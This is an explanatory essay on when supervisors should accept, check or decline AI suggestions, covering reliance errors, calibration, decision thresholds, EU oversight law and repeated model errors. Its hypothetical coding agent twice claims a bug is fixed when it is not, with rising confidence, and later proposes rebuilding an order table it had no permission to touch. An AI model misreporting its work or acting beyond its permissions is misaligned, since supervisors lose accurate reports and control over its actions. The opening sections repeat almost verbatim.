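# When to overrule a confident AI: human override of AI suggestions in supervised work

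## What it means to override an AI suggestion

Many people now supervise AI systems at work. The system proposes a diagnosis, a loan decision, a paragraph or a piece of code. The supervisor can accept, check, change or decline the proposal, and is responsible for the result. Overriding a suggestion means deciding not to follow it, whether by declining it, replacing it or stopping the system.

Suppose the nightly sales report at an online shop counts some orders twice. A developer gives the bug to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests software over many steps on her behalf. The agent changes the function that adds up the orders, runs the tests and says the bug is gone. She runs the report and still finds duplicates. She tells the agent, which changes the same function again and says the bug is gone, but it isn't. The agent then offers a third change, which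 differs from the second by a few lines. All the tests pass, and the agent's message is, if anything, more confident than before. She can accept the change into the shop's code, spend twenty minutes checking it, or decline it and look for the cause herself.

### Where a supervisor can step in

Some coding agents show a plan before they start. In this case, the plan might be to remove repeated order numbers before summing, then rerun the tests. Approving a plan means judging a diagnosis before any code exists, so objecting takes the least work at this stage. Here it is probably also the best time to object, since one line of the plan is enough to show that the agent is about to change the same function a third time. A sound plan can still lead to bad code.

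In action approval, the developer responds to permission prompts while the agent works, allowing or refusing steps such as a command that deletes and rebuilds a table of orders. She has to judge whether each step is safe and belongs to the task, not whether the fix will work, so she can rightly approve every command and still end up with a useless change.

Output review means judging the finished product before anyone uses it. The reviewer can't run the report on the new code and count the orders until this stage. By then, the agent may have already deleted rows from the live table, and rejecting its code will not bring them back.

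Readers of override figures need to know which of these decisions the figures count. A log of refused permission prompts reflects developers' worries about particular steps, but it is a poor guide to how often they found the finished code wrong.

### Right or wrong, accepted or overridden

At whatever point a supervisor steps in, the AI's suggestion is either right or wrong, and she either accepts or overrides it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) base their analysis of AI-assisted decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* on these four combinations.

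| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor accepts** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **Supervisor overrides** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, as when a developer accepts an AI's fix for a report that counts orders twice and the report still does. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, as when she rejects a fix that would have worked. Appropriate reliance is accepting right suggestions and overriding wrong ones because one can tell them apart. If she rejects a broken fix only out of irritation, her override is correct only by luck, so it takes a series of decisions to show appropriate reliance.

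In the table, overriding a wrong suggestion automatically produces the right answer, which fits some jobs better than others. It fits the yes-or-no decisions that Schoeffer and colleagues study, such as granting or refusing a loan. In software, rejecting a broken fix keeps a bad change out of the code, but the bug is still there and somebody has to find it.

### Reading an override rate

How often supervisors override an AI does not show how well they judge its suggestions. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes in a month, 80 right and 20 wrong. One developer overrides exactly the 20 wrong ones, so all 100 of her decisions are correct. A colleague also overrides 20 but has no idea which are wrong. On average he rejects 16 right changes and 4 wrong ones, accepts the other 16 wrong ones, and decides correctly 68 times. Both have an override rate of 20%. Someone who accepted every change unread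 would have decided correctly 80 times, more often than the colleague.

That last result is general. If a system is right in a share *p* of cases, and a supervisor who cannot tell right from wrong accepts a share *a* of its suggestions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that the expected share of correct decisions is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*).

For any system that is right more than half the time, this grows with *a* and reaches its maximum, *p*, when the supervisor accepts everything. Overriding without discernment only loses accuracy. (Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where a wrong acceptance costs far more than a wrong refusal, declining more often can still make sense.)

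A supervisor who can tell right suggestions from wrong ones can do much better. In the paper's ten-case example, seven suggestions are right and the supervisor follows seven. Depending on which seven she follows, the final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. But if a system is right 90% of the time, a supervisor who follows fewer than 80% of its suggestions will be less accurate than the system alone, however well she chooses which to override. An override rate therefore means little without knowing how accurate the system is. Overriding 2 suggestions in 100 could be perfect supervision if the system is right 98 times, and so could overriding 60 if it is right 40 times.

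Schoeffer and colleagues call it over-reliance when the share of suggestions followed exceeds the share that are right, and under-reliance when it falls short. By that standard, the supervisor who scored 40% did neither, since she followed seven of the ten suggestions and seven of the ten were right. Yet she accepted all three wrong suggestions and rejected three right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, sets out case-by-case definitions that cover both kinds of mistake, and I can see no reason for a supervisor to prefer definitions based on totals.

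## What it means to override an AI suggestion

Many people now supervise AI systems at work. The system proposes a diagnosis, a loan decision, a paragraph or a piece of code. The supervisor can accept, check, change or decline the proposal, and is responsible for the result. Overriding a suggestion means deciding not to follow it, whether by declining it, replacing it or stopping the system.

Suppose a developer at an online shop finds that the nightly sales report counts some orders twice. She gives the bug to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests software over many steps on her behalf. The agent changes the function that adds up the orders, runs the tests and says the bug is gone. She runs the report and still sees duplicates. She tells the agent, which changes the same function a second time and wrongly says the bug is gone. Its third change differs from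 the second by a few lines and passes all the tests, and its message is, if anything, worded more firmly than before. She can accept the change into the shop's code, spend twenty minutes checking it, or decline it and look for the cause herself.

### Where a supervisor can step in

Some coding agents show a plan before they start. In this case, the plan might be to remove repeated order numbers before summing, then rerun the tests. Approving a plan means judging a diagnosis before any code exists, so objecting at this stage takes the least work. It is probably also the best time to object here, since one line of the plan is enough to show that the agent is about to change the same function a third time. A sound plan can still lead to bad code.

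Action approval happens while the agent works. The developer sees a permission prompt before the agent takes a step, such as running a command that deletes and rebuilds a table of orders. She has to judge whether the step is safe and belongs to the task. That is separate from whether the fix will work, so she can rightly approve every command and still end up with a useless change.

Output review means judging the finished product before anyone uses it. This is the first stage at which the reviewer can run the report on the new code and count the orders. But it comes late, so if the agent has already deleted rows from the live table, rejecting its code will not restore them.

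Readers of override figures need to know which of these decisions the figures count. Developers refuse permission prompts because they are worried about particular steps, so a log of those refusals is a poor guide to how often they found the finished code wrong.

### Right or wrong, accepted or overridden

When a person reviews an AI suggestion, the suggestion is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or overrides it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues base their analysis of AI-assisted decisions on these four combinations in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023).

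| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accepts | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Supervisor overrides | Under-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, as when the developer takes the third fix and the report still counts orders twice. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, as when she discards the third fix even though it would have worked. Appropriate reliance means accepting right suggestions and overriding wrong ones because one can tell them apart. If she rejects a broken fix only out of irritation, her override is correct by luck. Showing appropriate reliance therefore takes a series of decisions rather than one.

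The table fits yes-or-no decisions better than it fits software work. Schoeffer and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, where overriding a wrong suggestion automatically produces the right answer. In software, rejecting a broken fix keeps a bad change out of the code, but the bug is still there and somebody has to find it.

### Reading an override rate

How often supervisors override an AI doesn't show how well they judge its suggestions. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes in a month, 80 right and 20 wrong. One developer overrides exactly the 20 wrong ones, so all 100 of her decisions are correct. A colleague also overrides 20 but picks them at random. On average, he rejects 16 right changes and 4 wrong ones and accepts the other 16 wrong ones, so 68 of his decisions are correct. Someone who accepted every change unread would have made 80 correct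 decisions, more than the colleague.

That last result is general. If a system is right in a share *p* of cases, and a supervisor who cannot tell right from wrong accepts a share *a* of its suggestions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that the expected share of correct decisions is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*).

For any system that is right more than half the time, this grows with *a* and reaches its maximum, *p*, when the supervisor accepts everything. On average, overriding without discernment only loses accuracy. (Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Where a wrong acceptance costs far more than a wrong refusal, declining more often can still make sense.)

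Their ten-case example shows how much a supervisor's discernment can raise or lower accuracy. Seven of the suggestions are right and the supervisor follows seven, but the final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% depending on which seven she follows. A good system also leaves limited room for overriding. If it is right 90% of the time, a supervisor who follows fewer than 80% of its suggestions will be less accurate than the system alone, however well she chooses. So an override rate means little without knowing the system's accuracy. Perfect supervision could involve two overrides in 100 if the system is right 98 times, or 60 if it is right 40 times.

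Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of suggestions than the share that are right, and under-reliance as following a smaller share. By that standard, the supervisor who scored 40% did neither, since she followed seven of the ten suggestions and seven of the ten were right. Yet she accepted all three wrong suggestions and rejected three right ones. Under the case-by-case definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), the first mistake is over-reliance and the second is under-reliance.

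Their review also explains why agreement with an AI is weak evidence of good judgement. If the developer had already decided to remove repeated order numbers, and the agent proposed the same, her acceptance would show only that the two agreed. Twenty of the 22 studies therefore had people answer first, then see the advice and possibly revise. Ten went further and scored only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed, checking whether people switched to right advice and resisted wrong advice. This measure is cleaner, but it requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which they often don't do in real work. The developer, for example, read the agent's fix without first writing her own.

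### Three things called confidence

Besides the code, the developer can see how certain the agent appears to be, and people use the word "confidence" for at least three different things. If she asks how likely the fix is to work, the agent may give a number, such as 95%. Its wording may also express confidence, as when it reports that it has found the root cause. Both are stated confidence, meaning text that the system produces about its own answer. The wording is much harder to score than the number, because nobody can say what percentage "this should now work" stands for.

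To measure run-to-run agreement, an observer gives the system the same task several times, starting each run with only the original task and no conversation history, and counts how often the same answer comes back. If eight of ten runs change the same function in the same way, agreement is 80%, regardless of any claims in the accompanying messages.

The developer's three near-identical fixes were retries within one session, so they aren't agreement of this sort, even though they look like it. The earlier attempts were still in context, and the third could have copied from the first two. Even agreement between separate runs measures only consistency, not correctness. If the code is easy to misread in one particular way, ten fresh starts can produce the same mistake ten times, which researchers call a self-consistent error.

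### Calibration and discrimination

When an AI states its confidence as a number, researchers can test that number for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. Discrimination is how well the AI gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

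Imagine three agents that each propose ten fixes, of which seven work.

| | Confidence in the seven that work | Confidence in the three that fail | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% each | 70% each | 70% | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 90% each | 60% each | 81% | 1 |
| Agent C | 60% for six, 70% for one | 90% each | 70% | 0 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Agent B is overconfident, with an average confidence of 81% against a success rate of 70%, but it is far more useful. A supervisor who had learned its habits could accept every fix marked 90%, decline every fix marked 60%, and never go wrong. Agent C's average confidence matches its success rate, but it is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It would fail a stricter test that compared confidence with results at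 each confidence level, since none of its 90% answers work, but Agent A would pass.

Good calibration helps a supervisor plan. If she knows that about three fixes in ten will fail, she can set aside time for checking. She also needs discrimination, meaning that the agent's confidence tends to be higher for fixes that work than for fixes that fail, to decide whether to accept the fix on her screen. If the agent also gave 95% confidence to the first two fixes, the same score on this one gives her no reason to treat it differently.

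### Earlier work on automation and algorithms

Supervising automation was difficult before AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plant operators whom automation had left to watch for faults. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operators also had to judge whether the automatic control was working well, even though it had been installed because it did the job better than they did. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The developer's task is easier because she can rerun the report. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two errors, misuse (over-reliance on automation) and disuse (neglect of automation, commonly because of false alarms). *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The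 crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of the automation.

Psychologists have since found both tendencies in people's use of statistical algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose to tie a bonus to either a model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often, although it was more accurate than the humans in every study. They chose before the forecasts in question were made, whereas a supervisor can judge each suggestion as it comes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that others cite this work as proof of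 a general distrust of algorithms, even though people who had not seen the model perform mostly preferred it. In one of their own experiments, people guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph moved 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's, and 30% towards the same advice labelled as other people's. The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was a person's own estimate. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

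## When to accept, check or decline

A supervisor can be right to favour algorithms or to be wary of them, depending on the suggestion and how serious a mistake would be. Supervisors can use decision theory to choose between accepting, checking or declining a suggestion, by comparing the average result of each option with gains and losses weighted by how likely they are.

The developer at the online shop has a fix from the coding agent on her screen. If she declines it, she finds and repairs the bug herself. She counts that option as zero and measures the others in hours gained or lost relative to it. Accepting the fix saves her *G* hours if it works and loses her *L* hours if it is wrong, including the time to trace the fault later and repair any damage. She thinks the fix has a chance *p* of being right.

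### The decision rule

Accepting without a check is worth, on average,

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Accepting a fix is better than declining it when *p*, the probability that the fix is right, is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a right fix and *L* is the loss from a wrong one. This threshold is 0.5 if the loss equals the gain, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain.

She can also check first. A check costs *c* hours whatever it finds, and it catches a share *s* of the wrong fixes. Suppose for now that it never flags a right one. She accepts a fix that passes and declines one that fails, so checking is worth

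*pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L* − *c*.

Compared with accepting unchecked, she pays *c* and avoids an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*sL*. Accepting therefore beats checking when (1 − *p*) is below *c*/(*sL*). Checking beats declining when the expression above is positive, or in terms of *p*, when *p* is above

(*c* + (1 − *s*)*L*) / (*G* + (1 − *s*)*L*).

Say that a working fix saves her one hour and a wrong one costs nine. A check takes twelve minutes (0.2 hours) and catches 80% of wrong fixes. She should then decline when *p* is below about 0.71, check between 0.71 and 0.97, and accept unchecked above 0.97. The expected hours at four values of *p* are:

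| Chance that the fix is right | Accept | Check | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −3.00 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0 |

Without a check, she would accept fixes with more than a 90% chance of being right and decline those with less. The check lets her use fixes she would otherwise decline, because a fix that passes is more likely to be right. A fix with an 80% chance of being right has about a 95% chance once it passes, which is above the 90% threshold.

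She will rarely know *p* to two decimal places, but she seldom needs that precision. If her best guess is between 0.75 and 0.95, she should check. She should start from how often the agent has been right on similar bugs. How much to adjust that guess when the agent repeats that it is confident is a separate question about evidence.

### What moves the thresholds

The table below changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

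| | Decline below | Accept unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Check takes 20 minutes | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Wrong fix costs 90 hours | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| Check catches 30% of wrong fixes | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Check also flags 20% of right fixes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Irreversible harm raises both thresholds. If a wrong fix would delete the only copy of the order table, *L* might be 90 hours, and even a fix with a 95% chance of being right is no longer worth checking, because one wrong fix in five gets past her check. If her check caught every error, it would be worth doing whenever *p* was above *c*/*G*, or 0.2, however large *L* was. Before an agent does something that she can't undo, it is often easier to reduce *L* than to estimate *p* more carefully. Backing up the table, for example, might reduce *L* to an hour.

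A weaker test narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile. In the example, if the check catches less than about 22% of wrong fixes, checking is never worthwhile, and she is better off accepting or declining without it. The shop's test suite may be that weak for this bug. The agent ran the tests before saying that its first change worked, but the report still counted orders twice. Passing them again would therefore be almost no evidence that the duplicates are gone. Running the report and counting the orders is a far better check, even if it takes longer.

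A check prevents the largest expected loss, *sGL*/(*G* + *L*), when accepting and declining are equally attractive. That maximum is 0.72 hours here, so a check of this quality is never worth more than about 43 minutes of her time.

False alarms make checking less useful because they lead her to decline some working fixes. If the check flags a share *f* of working fixes and she declines every fix it flags, the gain from checking falls from *pG* to *p*(1 − *f*)*G*. The "decline" threshold then rises and the "accept" threshold falls, as the last row shows. If she investigates the flags instead, she accepts some of those fixes but spends more time, so *c* rises.

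### Sensitivity and readiness to override

A supervisor can use the rule to decide what to do with her estimate of *p*, but the rule doesn't improve the estimate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the quality of her judgment from the decision she bases on it. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well she tells wrong suggestions from right ones. Her criterion is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she overrides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies both measures to language models that accept or reject recommendations, and points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because it tells wrong recommendations from right ones better or because it needs less evidence to reject one.

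To calculate sensitivity, a researcher needs the share of wrong suggestions that a supervisor overrides and the share of right ones that she overrides:

*d*′ = *z*(wrong ones overridden) − *z*(right ones overridden).

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who overrides 80% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones has a *d*′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. Someone who overrides right and wrong suggestions equally often has a *d*′ of zero.

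Three hypothetical supervisors each read the same 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and judge them without separately checking them. The supervisors have nearly the same sensitivity, with a *d*′ between 1.6 and 1.7, but different criteria. As before, accepting a right suggestion gains an hour and accepting a wrong one loses nine hours.

| | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Correct decisions | Net hours |
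|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 86 | −14 |
| Moderate | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80 | +28 |
| Strict | 19 of 20 | 39 of 80 | 60 | +32 |

The lenient supervisor makes the most correct decisions but loses 14 hours overall, because accepting ten wrong suggestions wastes 90 hours. The strict supervisor ends up with more time than the lenient one, despite declining nearly half of the right suggestions.

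*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best criterion from how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is and the ratio of costs to benefits. In this example, the odds that a suggestion is right start at 4 to 1, and accepting needs odds of at least 9 to 1. A supervisor should therefore accept only when what she sees in the code is at least 2.25 times as likely with a right suggestion as with a wrong one. By that standard, the strict supervisor overrides a little too readily. If she required slightly more evidence of a problem, she would override about 18 of the wrong suggestions and 29 of the right ones, but would gain only about two hours.

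Better sensitivity helps much more. A supervisor who overrode 18 of the 20 wrong suggestions and only 8 of the 80 right ones would gain 54 hours. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will mostly shift their criterion, so they will reject more good work along with the bad. Showing them that the test suite misses duplicate orders, and teaching them to count the orders on their own, should improve their sensitivity.

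*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not reveal whether a design has changed how much evidence people require. The paper compares AI that recommends an answer with AI built around hypotheses, and finds that people using the hypothesis-driven kind require about as much evidence as they do without AI.

The relative skill of person and system matters too. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral criterion works best when the two are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate, and can hurt when the person is. (Readers of these papers should check the signs. A negative criterion means a readiness to accept advice in *Beyond AI advice* and a readiness to reject it in *Beyond Accuracy*.)

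A supervisor who has her own evidence should also use a different criterion depending on what the system reports. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives this for a person working with an alarm. The person should treat the alarm as evidence, but not as conclusive, by being readier to call something a signal when the alarm has sounded and readier to dismiss it when the alarm is silent.

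### How the level of reliance limits accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues work out how the share of suggestions that a supervisor accepts limits her accuracy, whatever her skill. Their result for yes-or-no decisions follows from one line of arithmetic:

final accuracy = system's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with each term as a share of all cases. Overriding therefore improves on the system only if more overrides are correct than wrong.

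Suppose the system is right 80 times in 100. If the supervisor overrides 10 suggestions, her final accuracy lies between 70%, when every override is wrong, and 90%, when every override is correct. If she overrides 20, the range widens to 60–100%. But only 20 suggestions are wrong, so if she overrides 30, at least 10 of those are mistakes and she can reach at most 90%. At 40 overrides, the best she can do is match the system. In general, she can beat the system only if she overrides fewer than twice as many suggestions as it gets wrong.

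A supervisor who accepts too many suggestions can therefore still do better than the system if her few overrides are good, but one who overrides too many cannot.

Final accuracy alone is as poor a measure of a supervisor's judgement as her override rate. If a system is right 70% of the time, a supervisor who accepts only 30% of its suggestions, all of them right, ends up with 60% accuracy. So does one who accepts 90% and is wrong every time she overrides. Advice to accept more suggestions would help the first supervisor, but the second needs to learn to recognise the system's errors.

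Schoeffer and colleagues also apply the framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants shown one type of explanation accepted 86% of the AI's suggestions. They overrode it correctly in 4% of all cases and wrongly in 10%, so their final accuracy was 61.5%, lower than the AI's alone.

Luck can hide the same weakness in a small sample. If a system is right in seven cases out of ten, someone who accepts seven of its suggestions at random and overrules the other three has an 18% chance of beating it. Even over 100 cases, a person who randomly accepts 95 suggestions from a system that is right 60% of the time beats it almost a third of the time. A manager should want a longer record than that before crediting anyone with good judgement.

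All these limits concern accuracy, not hours saved. The strict supervisor in the earlier example overrode 58 of 100 suggestions from a system that was right 80% of the time, so she was bound to be less accurate than the system, yet she saved the most hours. Schoeffer and colleagues show how to replace accuracy with a score that penalises wrong acceptances more heavily than wrong overrides, which changes the limits. A supervisor who can estimate *G* and *L* may as well count the hours directly.

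### Reasons to decline a suggestion that may be right

The only reason to decline discussed so far is the risk of error. Other reasons would apply even if the developer knew that the fix worked.

The agent may have gone beyond what she asked for. She wanted a correct sales report, and it proposes to delete and rebuild the table of orders. That might well remove the duplicates, but she never gave it permission to touch the table, which may belong to another team. It is simpler to treat permission as a condition the agent must meet before she weighs *p* and *L* than to treat the overstep as a very large *L*. If the overstep were only a large *L*, a high enough *p* would always entitle the agent to do more than she had agreed to.

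Sometimes nobody can check the work. An agent might rewrite a pricing formula in a way that no one at the shop can follow, with results that will not show for a year. Then *s* is close to zero, so the supervisor must either accept or decline, and she has no past outcomes from which to estimate *p*. She can still trust the system on other grounds, such as its results on problems with known answers. Without such grounds, she has little reason to think that *p* is above the relevant threshold.

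Other work requires the supervisor to understand the result as well as get it right. An engineer who signs a safety calculation vouches that they followed it, so if they haven't read it, the signature is false even if every figure is correct. The developer has a milder version of this duty if she must repair the report when it breaks at night. A fix that works for reasons she doesn't understand leaves her poorly prepared for the next fault. She can ask for an explanation or a simpler version, and decline the fix if she gets neither.

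Finally, the suggestion may concern a goal that is up to the supervisor. Suppose the agent proposes leaving refunded orders out of the sales total. Whether to count them depends on what the owner wants the report to show. The agent can explain how each choice affects the figures, but if the owner prefers to count refunded orders, declining the proposal isn't under-reliance, because there was no right answer to miss.

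### When declining wastes value

The obvious objection is that whenever the developer declines a correct fix, she loses the hour it would have saved. A cautious supervisor can lose many hours this way without ever seeing a failure that might alert her, whereas the losses from accepting wrong suggestions tend to be visible.

The objection is correct whenever *p* is high enough for accepting or checking to be better than declining. At *p* = 0.8 in the worked example, a developer who declines 100 fixes gives up the 24 hours she would have gained by checking them. The objection is stronger when mistakes are easy to reverse. If a wrong fix wastes only one hour, accepting is better than declining whenever *p* is above 0.5.

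It also holds when declining itself does harm. The rule gives declining a value of zero because the developer can do the work herself at her usual pace. Suppose instead that declining a fix leaves a fault running and the shop loses two hours, while *G* and *L* stay the same. Accepting unchecked then beats declining when *p* is above (*L* − 2)/(*G* + *L*), which is 0.7, down from 0.9. In an emergency, doing nothing may cause much more harm, and waiting for certainty can be the worst option.

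Even a sensible policy wastes some good suggestions. At *p* = 0.6, the developer should decline all 100 fixes, even though 60 of them would have worked. In hindsight, each of those 60 counts as under-reliance, but accepting all 100 would have gained 60 hours and lost 360. The 60 good fixes do not show that she decided badly, unless she had a quick enough way to tell them apart from the other 40.

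The objection is weaker against reasons that do not depend on error, because the suggestion's value often isn't lost. The agent can ask for permission to rebuild the table, or explain the calculation to the engineer who has to sign it. The supervisor should still be honest about whether the reason applies. Most internal scripts don't need anyone's signature, and a developer who insists on understanding every line of a throwaway script is wasting time.

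### What EU law says about overriding

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override it. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system so that these people can decide, in any particular situation, not to use it or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

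The article sets no threshold for overriding and does not list acceptable reasons. It is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties has started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered through product-safety law. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users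 must comply by 2 August 2030.

Most coding and writing tools will fall outside Article 14 even then, because they are not high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is AI used in the eight areas on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement, but not general programming or writing. Even in those areas, a tool can be exempt if it poses no significant risk and its purpose is, for example, to improve the result of work a person has already completed. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

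Whether a tool is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on the kind of text it produces. A writing assistant for judges who are interpreting the law can be high-risk, and so can a system that monitors and evaluates programmers' performance. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would class a system as high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. Under the draft, a business can also take on a provider's obligations by changing a system's intended purpose. For example, an employer could take them on by turning a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants.

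## What repeated confidence shows about correctness

The decision rule takes *p*, the chance that a fix is right, as given. To estimate *p* better, the developer at the online shop could give the coding agent the duplicate-orders bug five times, starting fresh each time. If all five runs produce the same fix with messages that sound certain, how much she should raise *p* depends on how often the agent's runs agree when it is wrong.

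### The arithmetic of agreement

The simplest case is a yes-or-no vote. Suppose the developer thinks a fix is as likely to work as not, and asks the AI in five separate runs whether it will. Each answer has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the first answer is yes, she should put the probability that the fix will work at 0.60. Each further yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so five in a row bring them to 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.88.

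In the earlier worked example, she declined fixes below 0.71 and accepted those above 0.97 without checking them. Five agreeing votes would therefore move this fix from "decline" to "check", and nine would move it to "accept".

Agreement among independent runs that write their own fixes would be even stronger evidence, because there are many possible wrong fixes and the runs would rarely all choose the same one. If each run finds the right fix 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random from ten wrong ones, five runs are about 760,000 times as likely to agree on the right fix as on any particular wrong one, so a fix they all chose would almost certainly be right.

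All of this rests on independence. Without it, she needs the likelihood ratio, which compares how often agreement occurs in the two cases:

likelihood ratio = (share of right answers on which the runs agree) / (share of wrong answers on which the runs agree)

odds after seeing agreement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for the four extra yes votes is about 5. If the agent repeats its answer as often when wrong as when right, the ratio is 1, and a belief of 0.60 stays at 0.60 however many times she runs it. A confident report also has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the agent always says it has found the root cause.

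An agent that is right 60% of the time might have a 60% chance of solving each bug, in which case repeated runs help a lot. Or it might always solve six bugs in ten and always fail on the other four in the same way. The second agent's runs agree on every bug, so their agreement is no evidence that a fix is correct. The developer can't tell which kind of agent she has from five matching runs on a single bug.

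### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often language models repeat their mistakes. They took the answer a model gives with randomness switched off, then drew 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent. If any differed in meaning, they counted it as inconsistent.

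The researchers then tested semantic entropy, an error detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a warning. Across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions, it distinguished right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Part of this failure follows from the definition, since the detector relies on spread and self-consistent errors are chosen for having none. But detectors that ignore spread also did worse on self-consistent errors. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

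Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, agreement among a model's repeated answers will become weaker evidence of correctness as models improve, even though their answers will be right more often. The models in that study date from 2024, so tests of newer models matter more.

The most recent comes from researchers at the asset manager Vanguard. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four finance sets. They put each question to the models again in altered forms, for example with new wording or shuffled options, and scored how consistent the answers were. With a cut-off of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, their counts were:

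| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 66% |

The models were consistent on 93% of their right answers and 60% of their wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Consistency therefore raised the chance that an answer was right only from 91% to 94%. Inconsistency was much more informative, lowering that chance to 66%. If the same ratios applied to the developer's bug, agreement would raise her confidence in the fix from 0.60 to 0.70, and disagreement would lower it to 0.22. So fresh starts may be more useful to her for exposing a bad fix than for confirming a good one.

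A stricter test of consistency would not have helped much, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. The problem was worst in the set that asked for calculations from financial tables instead of a choice among options, where 83% of the errors were consistent. Even if every right answer in that set had been consistent too, the likelihood ratio could not have exceeded 1.2. Because Zhang and colleagues changed the questions between attempts, answers from exact reruns would probably agree even more often, whether right or wrong.

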